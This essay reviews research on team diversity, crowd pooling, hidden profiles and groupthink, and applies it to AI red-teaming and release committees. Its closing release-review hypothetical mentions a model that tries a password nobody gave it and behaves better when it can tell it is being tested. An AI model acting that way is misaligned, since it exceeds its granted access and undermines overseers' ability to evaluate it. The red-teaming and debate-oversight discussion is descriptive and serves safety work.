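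Grim and colleagues changed this by making the rings smoother. They gave random values to only some of the positions, spaced a few apart, and filled in the rest with straight lines, so that nearby solutions had similar values. Agents that did well on one ring now tended to do well on others. Agents whose steps included both 1 and 12 did well on most of the smoother rings, probably because the short step finds nearby improvements and the long one skips over worse solutions.

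Once the average gap between the random values exceeded four positions, teams of the nine best agents overtook the random teams. The best agents' advantage was consistent but tiny, about half a percent when the gap was six.

Other changes favoured the random teams again. With an average gap of eight, they again outperformed the teams of best agents when agents could have steps of up to 24 instead of 12. Random teams also benefited when all members searched from the same position at once and the team adopted the best position found, although Hong and Page had reported that how team members worked together made no difference. Larger teams favoured random agents, and smaller ones favoured the best. In many respects, teams that combined top agents with random ones did better than either kind alone. This may be the most useful result for anyone assembling a real team, because it suggests starting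 with experts and then adding people who work differently.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that the models can't reliably show whether or when diversity beats ability. That seems fair. The simulation proves that a team of the best individuals isn't always the best team, but an AI company can't use it to decide which kind of team to choose.

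### How much of this applies to safety work

The agents have no personalities, and "diversity" in the simulation means only that their lists of steps differ. Thompson noted that one could call the same number "hostility" and conclude that teams should be made up of people who dislike each other. To apply the result to personality, we would need evidence that people with different personalities search differently. A persistent tester, for example, might reword one attack fifty times while a restless one tries fifty topics, and a red team with both would try a wider range of attacks. But if both learned the job from the same list of known attacks, their personalities may make little difference to what they try.

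Red-teaming is the part of safety work that most resembles the simulation. There are far more possible prompts than anyone can test, and testers can build on each other's partial successes. It is often obvious when an attack has worked, for example when a chatbot gives instructions it is supposed to refuse. It is less clear whether the problem is more like a random ring or a smooth one. A small change in wording can turn a refusal into a full answer, which suggests a random ring. But an experienced tester's tricks probably work on more than one AI model, in which case expertise should matter more. A red team also looks for many different faults, whereas the simulated agents look for a single high point. Studies of people who look for faults in software are therefore a better guide.

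The model fits rating and release decisions badly. Its agents all recognise a better answer as soon as one of them finds it, but reviewers may not. If one pharmacist marks a dangerous painkiller recommendation as unsafe and four colleagues mark it safe, they might outvote her. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as better. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* describes how scientists with the same evidence can reach different verdicts because they apply different but legitimate standards, a possibility that earlier models leave out.

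These decisions also involve very few options. A committee that must launch a model, restrict it or hold it back has only three. Duijf's *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* explains that models like Hong and Page's can't represent a choice between two answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe". In his version with ten options, diverse teams and expert teams did equally well.

Finally, a team in the simulation loses nothing by checking a worse position, because it stays where it is. On a real panel, somebody has to investigate every false alarm, and the others may stop listening to a member who raises too many. Hong and Page acknowledged that they had left out communication and learning. They suggested that firms might hire people who see problems in similar terms but solve them differently. A red team could follow this advice by agreeing on how to describe and report failures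 while letting each tester search for them in their own way.

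## Pooling separate judgements: cancer diagnosis and estimating crowds

The agents in Hong and Page's simulation build on each other's solutions, whereas crowd raters work separately, and variety improves their pooled judgement only if they make different mistakes. Separate judgements are easier to study than teamwork because researchers can use questions with known answers, such as whether a patient had cancer or how many sweets are in a jar.

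### The arithmetic of a crowd

Suppose a chatbot's answer deserves a severity score of 60 out of 100, and three reviewers give it 50, 70 and 90. They are wrong by 10, 10 and 30 points, so their squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 366.7. The reviewers' average score is 70, which is wrong by 10, so the crowd's squared error is 100. The variance of the scores, meaning their average squared distance from 70, is 266.7. These figures are connected, because 100 = 366.7 − 266.7. The same relationship holds for any set of estimates:

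crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

Page introduced this identity as the diversity prediction theorem. It implies that the squared error of a crowd's average estimate is never larger than the average squared error of its members' estimates. It also implies that if the members of two groups are equally accurate on average, the group with more varied estimates will have the more accurate average.

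Making a group more diverse may not make it more accurate, because people who add variety may also add error. If the third reviewer had given a score of 100 instead of 90, the variance would have risen to 422.2. The average individual squared error would have risen more, to 600, so the crowd's squared error would have gone up from 100 to 177.8. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* makes this objection. The identity is true whether diversity helps or harms, so it can't show which happens in practice. In that paper's own mathematical model of how people make estimates, diversity has no benefit.

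The error correlation is more useful for predicting the effect of changing a panel. It measures how much two judges tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same items. To calculate it, a researcher lists each judge's errors on a set of items, with overestimates as positive numbers and underestimates as negative ones, and correlates the two lists. For example, if two reviewers both overrate the danger of answers about drugs and underrate the danger of answers about hacking, their error correlation is positive.

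Suppose that n judges all have the same error variance, s², and that each pair has an error correlation of r. The error variance of their average is then:

s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of five judges has a fifth of one judge's error variance if r is 0, and the same error variance as one judge if r is 1. If r is .30, the error variance of the five-judge average is .44 s², and it cannot fall below .30 s² however many judges the company adds.

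Suppose the company replaces some of the five reviewers to get a wider mix of personalities, and r falls from .30 to .25. The panel's error variance drops to .40 s², the same as if the company had added two more reviewers of the original kind. But if the change also raises individual error variance by 10%, the panel's error variance is 1.1 × .40 s², or .44 s², so the loss of individual skill cancels out the gain in independence and the panel is exactly as accurate as before.

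Mixing two types of people also lowers only some of the correlations. A panel of three calm reviewers and two anxious ones contains ten pairs, six of them mixed. If the mixed pairs had an error correlation of .20 and the others stayed at .30, the panel's average correlation would be .24.

The formula leaves out constant bias. If every reviewer scores every answer ten points too low, their average will also be ten points too low. This shared leniency doesn't affect r, and adding reviewers who are just as lenient won't correct it.

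### When several doctors beat the best one

In a 2016 study described in the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues tested pooling on real diagnoses. They used two datasets from earlier research on breast and skin cancer, with more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors. They calculated each doctor's accuracy, then combined the doctors' independent diagnoses using two rules. The majority rule takes the diagnosis that most of the doctors gave, while the other rule takes the diagnosis of the most confident doctor.

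Kurvers and colleagues compared each group with its own best member, which is a much harder test than comparing it with the average member. Pooled diagnoses were better than the best doctor's only when the doctors were similarly accurate, and were worse when accuracy varied too much. This was true for groups of different sizes, and whether the best doctor was excellent or mediocre.

For example, if three doctors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If one doctor is right 90% of the time and the other two only 60%, the vote is right about 79% of the time, because the weaker two often outvote the best. The same could happen on a safety panel that mixed careful and careless reviewers, because although they might well make different mistakes, they would also differ in accuracy.

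*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of X-rays and MRI scans of the lower back, reached the same result. Groups got better at detecting real problems and recognising healthy spines as more ratings were pooled, but a group beat its best rater only when its members performed at a similar level. The study recommends pooling when nobody knows how accurate the individual raters are, since the group still does better than its average member. Companies with newly recruited raters are often in this position.

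The confidence rule is riskier for safety review because it gives the most influence to whoever sounds surest, and some people are habitually sure of themselves. A mix of bold and hesitant reviewers would then behave much like a panel of bold ones, unless the company first checked whose confidence was justified.

Pooling can also reduce missed dangers and false alarms at the same time. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, applied three rules for combining several radiologists' separate judgements of mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. Each rule determined whether to recall the patient for further tests. One was a majority rule, and the other two were versions of a quorum rule, which recalls the patient if enough radiologists favour it. All three rules found more cancers than single radiologists did and caused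 fewer unnecessary recalls.

For example, suppose five reviewers each catch half of all dangerous chatbot answers, wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones, and make their errors independently of one another.

| Rule for blocking an answer | Dangerous answers blocked | Safe answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 50% | 10% |
| Any one of five flags it | 97% | 41% |
| At least two of five flag it | 81% | 8% |
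| At least three of five flag it | 50% | 1% |

Requiring flags from two of the five reviewers is better in both respects than relying on one reviewer. Real reviewers share blind spots, so they would gain less from pooling their judgements. If all five overlooked the same half of the dangerous answers, no rule for combining their flags could recover those answers.

If the rule for pooling judgements lets a single flag decide the outcome, an unusually anxious reviewer might cause most of the false alarms, but she might also catch some problems that everyone else would have missed. Under a majority rule, she would rarely change the outcome.

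### Differences in background

Organisations that try to create diversity most often seek it in age, sex or race. De Oliveira and Nisbett (2018), in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, used simulations and surveys to test whether this kind of diversity makes small crowds more accurate. They identified three conditions a socially diverse crowd must meet to outperform a uniform one: people's social identity must predict their judgements, its effect must be at least moderate in size, and the average estimates of the different social groups must fall on either side of the true value.

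Mixing two groups of reviewers removes bias only if the groups err in opposite directions. Suppose the correct severity score is 60, and reviewers from one country give an average of 50 while those from another give 70. A panel drawn equally from both countries will average 60, the correct score. But if the two averages are 65 and 75, the mixed panel will average 70, and a panel drawn only from the first country would do better. Likewise, mixing calm and anxious reviewers removes bias only if the calm ones underrate danger and the anxious ones overrate it. If both types underrate it, the company should use more of the type that underrates it less.

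According to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018), De Oliveira and Nisbett found that small, real crowds could be wiser than individuals, as earlier research had found, but that social diversity added little to their accuracy. They counted differences in interests and religion as social diversity, as well as gender and race. They didn't dispute that a jury or a board may need diverse members to represent people's interests fairly. A company could likewise have good reasons to recruit raters from many countries even if this didn't improve accuracy.

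### Differences in how people think

Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, got much larger gains by changing how people thought about a question. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group was told to follow its intuition and had seven to ten seconds for each answer. Another was told to think carefully about its reasons and ignore first impressions, and a control group received no such instructions. These two groups had as long as they liked.

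In the first study, 152 people estimated the dates of 40 historical events. In the second, 98 people gave the probabilities of a win, a draw or a loss in 48 matches at the 2018 football World Cup, and Keck and Tang compared these with the probabilities implied by betting odds. In the third, 3,695 people each guessed one person's weight from a photograph. Keck and Tang then drew crowds at random from the answers, thousands of times, and averaged the estimates in each. The mixed crowds were half intuitive and half analytical. These are the average errors of the largest crowds, which had between 30 and 48 members:

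| Task | Analytical | Intuitive | No instructions | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical dates (years) | 87.7 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 52.3 |
| Football forecasts (percentage points) | 15.9 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 10.5 |
| Body weight (pounds) | 27.2 | 33.5 | 28.8 | 19.8 |

The mixed crowds did best at all three tasks, and their errors were about a third smaller than those of crowds without instructions. The football forecasts also improved, though by less, when Keck and Tang scored them against the actual results instead of the odds.

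Error correlations help explain the gain. For the historical dates, the average correlation was .18 between two analytical judges, .07 between two intuitive judges and −.03 between one of each. For the football forecasts, the corresponding correlations were .79, .83 and .41. Football forecasters who used the same style thus made very similar errors, so adding more of them helped little. Increasing the number of analytical forecasters from one to 31 reduced the error only from 21.0 to 15.9 points, while a single mixed pair had an error of 13.9.

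The results for weight show that less accurate people can improve a crowd. Individual intuitive guesses were off by 39.5 pounds on average, compared with 31.6 for analytical ones, yet replacing half of an analytical crowd with intuitive guessers made it more accurate. The two styles must often have erred in opposite directions. If they had erred in the same direction on every photograph, a large mixed crowd would have been off by about 30 pounds, halfway between the errors of the two single-style crowds, instead of 19.8.

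These are impressive gains for a brief instruction and a time limit, and replication by other researchers would be reassuring. In groups of only two, the advantage of mixed over analytical pairs was clear for football but uncertain for dates and weights. Keck and Tang warn that adding intuitive judgements probably won't help where intuition is much less accurate, for example in formal logic. Recognising a dangerous drug combination may be similar, since a reviewer who has never heard of the interaction has no useful intuition about it.

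Still, a company could easily try this with its own raters, without needing to know anything about their personalities. It could ask half of them for a quick first impression of each chatbot answer and the other half for a reasoned assessment, then average the scores.

### Doctors and AI models

Humans and AI systems differ more than any two doctors do, so a pool that includes both is a good test of whether different kinds of judges make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Doctors had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five large language models listed their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases. An expert panel had approved the correct answers in advance.

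Zöller and colleagues pooled the lists by giving a diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. They weighted the points by the source's accuracy on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

Groups that combined physicians and models were more accurate than groups of either alone. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and all five together outperformed 85% of physicians, but adding one physician to any of the models still improved the result. Adding the least accurate model to a group of physicians also generally helped slightly, even though that model was less accurate than the average physician. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

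The reason is that the models and physicians missed different cases. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, individual physicians named it 30% to 38% of the time, and pools of five physicians named it 55% to 65% of the time. The models agreed with each other more than they agreed with physicians, especially when the models were wrong. A panel of several models may therefore contain fewer independent opinions than it appears to. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that three models representing different styles of reasoning forecast events better than a vote of 25, although choosing the most dissimilar models didn't consistently help.

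This method works better for safety questions with many possible answers. There are tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, so doctors who are wrong tend to disagree with each other, while those who are right agree. When the only options are "safe" and "unsafe", reviewers who are wrong all give the same answer. Asking them to name the most serious way a new model could cause harm is closer to diagnosis, because that question also has many possible answers.

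The study used models from 2023 and 2024. Current ones are far stronger, so physicians would probably rescue fewer cases today. Zöller and colleagues also caution that the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over very ordinary or very difficult ones. They regard the measured improvement as an upper limit on what clinics could expect.

A large gap in accuracy can remove the benefit of working together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, a clinician and an AI system each assessed a case, and the system then summarised where they agreed and differed. Clinicians who worked this way scored 82% or 85%, depending on who went first, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The AI system alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the joint scores. Working with the system improved the clinicians' scores, but there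 was no sign that adding a clinician improved on the system alone. One would expect this from Kurvers and colleagues' results when one judge is much better than the other. However, the clinicians in this trial saw the AI's opinion before giving their final answers, and groups that share opinions before judging have problems of their own.

### Did anyone test personality?

At least one experiment paired people by personality and pooled their estimates. Kriti Jain, Neil Bearden and Allan Filipowicz of the business school INSEAD gave 350 people personality tests, then put them into pairs with either very similar or very different personalities. Each person predicted how a particular team would do at the World Cup and estimated the number of M&Ms in a jar. Weisul, in *Crowdsourcing*, a CBS News article, reports the results:

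| | Correct World Cup predictions | Average error for the M&Ms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different personalities | 42% | 23% |
| Pairs with similar personalities | 32% | 26% |
| Individuals | just under 30% | 48% |

This is the most direct support for mixing personalities. The researchers thought that people with very different personalities would probably rely on different information, making their errors more independent. If a ten-point gain in correct predictions carried over to safety ratings, it would be valuable.

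There is reason for caution, though, because Weisul doesn't say which traits the pairs differed in, how the researchers combined two predictions into one, or whether the differences were statistically significant. The gain for the M&Ms was also only three percentage points.

The figures for individuals are also puzzling. If two people's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, averaging their estimates should reduce a typical error of 48% to about 34%. The similar pairs had an error of 26%, which averaging would produce only if their errors had a correlation of about −.4. It would be strange if people chosen for their similarity erred so strongly in opposite directions. Perhaps a few wild guesses inflated the individual average, or the pairs did something other than average their answers. The M&M results are therefore weak evidence about how personality affects errors.

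Research on twins offers indirect evidence, because genes influence personality as well as ability. In *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser*, Barneron, Yaniv and colleagues (2024) asked 602 twins, each working alone, to estimate the number of sweets in nine photographed jars. The participants' average age was about 12 in the first study and about 16 in the second. The researchers then averaged each participant's guesses with their twin's, and separately with those of every other participant of the same kind.

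Among identical twins, pairs of unrelated people were more accurate than pairs of siblings by 0.11 standard deviations in both studies. Among non-identical twins, who share about half of their genetic variation, unrelated pairs had no significant advantage. The difference between the two kinds of twin is less certain than these results suggest, because in the first study the advantage among same-sex non-identical twins was 0.06, not far below the 0.11 for identical twins, although in the second study it was −0.09.

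Barneron and colleagues suggest personality as one possible link between genes and judgement, but cognitive ability is another, and they didn't test either explanation. The result is also of limited use to someone recruiting reviewers, because the gain came from replacing an identical twin with a stranger, and almost every panel already consists of strangers. If even ordinary siblings do about as well as unrelated people, a panel of strangers with similar temperaments may not lose much.

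In these studies, therefore, only differences in thinking style and between humans and AI models clearly made judges' errors less alike. Demographic differences made crowds only slightly more accurate, and the personality experiment reported accuracy but not error correlations. Some people naturally trust their intuition more than others, but this may not produce the same variety as Keck and Tang's instructions. Their control group was free to think in any way it liked, and presumably included people of both kinds. Its members' errors had a correlation of .16 for the historical dates and .90 for the football forecasts, so whatever natural variety they had did little to make their errors independent.

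## Groups that discuss: scattered information, dissent and groupthink

People who judge separately cannot share what they know. This hardly matters when they have all read the same chatbot answer, but the members of a release committee have often seen different evidence. In principle, they can combine it by talking, and psychologists have been testing how often groups do this since the 1980s.

### When each member has only part of the evidence

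*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrated the difficulty with three people, X, Y and Z, who must choose between options A and B. Seven clues favour A and four favour B, and all are equally convincing.

| Member | Clues for A | Clues for B |
|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
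| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 |

Each person has four clues for B and three for A, so all three people will probably prefer B before they meet. A has more support overall, but they can find this out only by telling each other what they know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

Stasser and Titus gave groups of four students a similar problem, asking them to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the rest, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, although the group had all eight between them. Stasser and Titus warned everyone that the others in their group might know things they did not.

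When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose candidate A, compared with only 18% when the information was scattered among members. In the groups whose information most favoured candidate B, discussion raised the share of members who mistakenly preferred him from 61% to 75%.

Initial majorities were very hard to overturn. In the 25 groups where three members agreed at the start and the fourth disagreed, the fourth member's candidate never won. All seven groups that chose A despite having scattered information included at least two people who already preferred him.

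One reason is that a clue is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose that anyone who knows a clue has a 40% chance of mentioning it. A clue that all three people in the table know then has a 78% chance of being mentioned, compared with 40% for a clue that only one person knows. On average, the group would hear about three of the seven clues for A and about three of the four for B. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which here is B.

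Stasser and Titus defined the best candidate as the one with the most support in the available information. They had no independent standard of correctness, and a group that took one of candidate A's bad points very seriously could reasonably have chosen someone else.

### How often groups fail

A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled the results of 65 experiments on hidden profiles, which spanned a quarter of a century. Groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024).

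According to *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021), the meta-analysis also found that groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew (a correlation of .56) and when they spent more of the discussion on those facts (.25). Both correlations are far larger than the correlation of about .02 between diversity and performance in workplace teams.

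Some groups do reach the right answer. Sharika and colleagues asked groups of three to six people to choose a new university lecturer from three candidates, and 23 of the 44 groups chose correctly. The researchers had told participants that one candidate was the most suitable and that every fact counted equally, which may have helped. The successful groups did not talk for noticeably longer than the others.

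Sharing every fact may not be enough either. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would still fail, because people judge new facts by whether they fit their existing preference. In another experiment they describe, 40% of groups solved the problem when members exchanged facts before revealing their preferences, compared with 7% when preferences came first.

### Starting from different opinions

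Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to make groups examine the evidence more thoroughly. In some groups, they gave two members information favouring candidate B and the other two information favouring C. These groups did no better. However, the members' actual preferences often differed from the intended ones, so this was a poor test of whether disagreement helps.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), groups of three students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. In the hidden-profile groups, each member saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, but four good and two bad for each of the others.

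Participants studied their information, privately named their preferred candidate and then handed everything back. The experimenters used these preferences to form the groups, so they could compare groups with the same scattered information but different mixtures of opinion.

| Before the discussion | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |
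| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and none preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |

Disagreement helped groups choose the best candidate even when every member initially preferred a wrong one. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. They also talked more about the best candidate, which statistically accounted for their greater success. In one group that agreed, members mentioned no facts and only told each other whom they preferred before choosing him.

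The benefit was the same whether one member disagreed with two others or all three disagreed. A single dissenter might therefore be enough, at least in a group of three.

The gain from 7% to 26% only just reached statistical significance, and about three quarters of the groups in which everyone was wrong still failed. Having someone who already preferred the best candidate made a much bigger difference. This person had no more information than anyone else, but kept the others talking about that candidate. Participants also knew that a correct answer existed and that finding it could win them a prize, whereas a release committee may never learn whether it was right.

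### Real dissent and devil's advocates

A committee whose members all agree could ask one of them to play devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Each participant read what seemed to be other people's arguments about how much compensation to award in a case. Most of these people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In two versions of the experiment, one person argued for a high award, either because she believed it was right or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both versions, so any difference in participants' thinking had to come from whether they thought she meant what she said.

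In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion was unknown. The sincere dissenter did better than all three on the number and quality of solutions people produced. The paper also cites an earlier comparison of the two, in which a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view.

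Nemeth's explanation is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending (*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Behavioral Scientist). When an opponent is sincere, her colleagues can judge the strength of their case partly by whether she changes her mind.

These studies measured what individuals thought, not whether groups made the right decision. Devil's advocates look more useful in studies of group decisions. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, and Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to see. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues cite, each member had to argue for a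 different candidate. The groups exchanged more of the information that only some members had at the start, but their decisions were no better.

Real dissent is therefore probably better than the assigned kind, but a devil's advocate seems better than nothing if nobody on the committee disagrees.

### Opinion, information or personality?

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment separates the effect of differences of opinion from that of differences in information. Information was scattered in the same way in all the hidden-profile groups, so their different success rates must have come from members' opinions. The groups could gain from discussion because their members had different information, but they rarely did when members agreed.

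None of these researchers reported the effect of mixing personalities. Temperament might contribute to differences of opinion, since an anxious reviewer and a calm one could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. In a pretest, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 83 people partial descriptions of the pilots. Nine people chose the best candidate, while 21, 27 and 26 chose the three weaker ones. The descriptions were similar but not identical, so small differences in the facts may explain some of this spread. Temperament may explain some of the rest, as may experience or chance.

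A company that wants disagreement on a panel can privately ask potential members what they think of the release. This is more direct than giving them a personality test, especially since differences in personality had almost no link with conflict in workplace teams.

Temperament might matter more to whether people voice their doubts. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that dissent is useless if nobody expresses it. A very agreeable reviewer might keep quiet to avoid an argument. That would be a reason to include someone who doesn't mind arguing, but it concerns how agreeable reviewers are rather than how much they differ in agreeableness. Changing the group's habits may also work. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups that encouraged independent, critical thinking outperformed groups that valued consensus.

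### Groupthink

The best-known account of how agreement harms decisions is groupthink, a theory the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in the early 1970s. It describes groups whose members want unanimity so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. They overestimate their own power and morality, explain away warnings and pressure anyone who objects. Some members, called "mindguards", protect the group from unwelcome information.

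Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the research on groupthink. Janis developed the theory from four disastrous American decisions: the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, the invasion of North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

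Janis first proposed four conditions that make groupthink more likely: the group is close-knit, it is isolated from outsiders, its leader promotes a preferred option, and it has no methodical procedure for making decisions. He later added similar ideology among members, stress from an outside threat and low self-esteem.

Later studies of historical cases support only part of this account. Tetlock and colleagues, whose 1992 analysis Esser describes as the most ambitious, compared ten decisions using books and articles about them. They agreed with Janis about which of his original cases involved groupthink. Faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to pressure for agreement, but closeness among members and stressful circumstances were not. Herek, Janis and Huth examined 19 international crises and found that American presidents got worse results when their advisers'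 decision process had more defects. This is a good reason to follow a careful procedure, but it doesn't show that a desire for unanimity caused the defects.

The conditions are also a poor guide to whether a decision was good or bad. Esser reports that McCauley checked Janis's cases for eight conditions and found five in both the Bay of Pigs decision and the careful final decision of the missile crisis. He found more in the Marshall Plan (four) than at Pearl Harbor (three).

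Researchers can disagree even about who belonged to a group. Raven studied the Watergate cover-up, in which President Nixon and his aides hid their connection to a burglary, and concluded that the twelve people involved were not close-knit. Janis replied that only five people really made the decisions, and that those five were close-knit. If researchers can interpret a case this freely, it is hard to see what could count against groupthink theory.

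Experimental evidence on groupthink is limited. Fewer than two dozen studies tested groupthink itself between 1972 and 1998, according to Montgomery College's *Groupthink*. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables, with mixed results. Esser cites an earlier review in which most studies only partly supported the theory.

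Some experiments on hidden profiles support parts of groupthink theory. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite one in which groups made better decisions under a leader who invited participation than under a directive one, provided the leader's own information pointed to the wrong choice. The finding that groups do better with a critical culture than with a consensual one also fits the theory.

Popular accounts that use groupthink to explain any famous failure are still mostly anecdotal. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* lists examples including the Challenger space shuttle launch, the drug thalidomide and the Edsel, an unpopular Ford car. People who know that a decision ended badly can easily find signs of false confidence, and they rarely look for the same signs in decisions that turned out well.

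The condition for groupthink that is relevant to personality is similarity among members, but Janis meant similar ideology. His theory gives little reason to expect groupthink among five people who are all calm but hold different political views.

### What discussion costs

Working together has drawbacks even in a friendly, open-minded group. The most obvious is that it takes more time. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment, the groups that disagreed took about ten minutes longer, or half an hour of extra work across three people. The number of pairs who have to understand each other also grows quickly, from three in a group of three to 21 in a group of seven.

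Misunderstanding is another drawback. A tester who tells a committee that an attack "works" may mean that it succeeded once in fifty attempts, while a colleague assumes that it succeeds every time. Neither has any reason to ask, so the confusion may last until the vote.

Discussion can also interfere with thinking. Only one person can speak at a time, so the others have to remember their own points while they listen, and may lose track of an idea before they can explain it. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes list information overload among the causes of failure in hidden-profile experiments. A meta-analysis of 72 studies, reported in *The Psychologist*, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, found that groups that talked more tended to share less of the information that only some members had. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' groups show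 that longer discussions can also reveal more, so a chair should probably focus more on whether people are saying anything new than on how long they talk.

### Debate judged by people and by AI models

In an experiment from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether the benefits of discussion outweigh these drawbacks when people judge claims made by AI. They studied a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right.

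The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question in writing. The judges answered before and after reading the debate, and in some conditions they then discussed it. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The human part of the experiment involved 507 people.

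Reading a debate raised the accuracy of people judging alone from 41.3% to 57.6%, but questioning a single AI adviser that argued for one answer did not help. People who went on to discuss the question in small groups were 63.0% accurate after the debate and 62.2% accurate after the discussion, so the discussion did not improve their accuracy.

Carro and colleagues also calculated how groups would have done by voting after the debate. A simple majority would have been right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by each person's confidence 65.3%. These figures are too close to the 62.2% for groups that discussed to show that voting is more accurate, but voting doesn't require a meeting. Discussion probably added little because everyone had read the same debate, so group members had no scattered evidence to combine.

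AI judges were more likely to follow the majority than the evidence. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Forcing agreement also made the panels less accurate.

Mixed panels benefited from discussion in a study by Carro and colleagues, who drew judges from five models and gave them different demographic descriptions. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven copies fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8%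 of the time.

This is good evidence that variety can make discussion more useful, but it isn't evidence about personality. The mixed panels differed in both model and demographic description, so we can't tell which mattered. Carro and colleagues also instructed the AI judges to hold true or false beliefs, and chose judges weaker than the debaters. Today's best models might respond differently.

### A release review with scattered test results

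Suppose three reviewers have to decide whether to launch a model. All three have read two reassuring reports, one that the model refuses a standard list of dangerous requests and one that outside testers found no serious faults. Each reviewer has also seen one slightly worrying result that the others haven't. One noticed that the model gives more detail about pathogens than its predecessor did. Another saw it try to use a password that nobody had given it, and the third found that it behaves better when it can tell it is being tested.

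If every result counts equally, each reviewer has two reasons to launch and one to wait, so all three vote to launch. But between them they have three reasons to wait and only two to launch. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example about a criminal trial. Counting the votes differently would not help, because nobody would object even if a single objection could block the launch. The reviewers have to pool their test results.

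The simplest solution is for everyone to read all the results before forming an opinion. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment, every group whose members had full information from the start made the right choice. If there is too much to read, each reviewer could write down what only she has seen, and the committee could go through these notes before anyone says how she would vote.

The company could also ask for each reviewer's initial opinion in private. If the reviewers all agree, it could add someone who sincerely disagrees or, failing that, appoint a devil's advocate. It could also have the committee imagine that the launch has gone badly and explain why. Nicholson and colleagues found that a similar exercise improved both information sharing and decisions in a hiring task. The chair should probably speak last, in case her own results are misleading.

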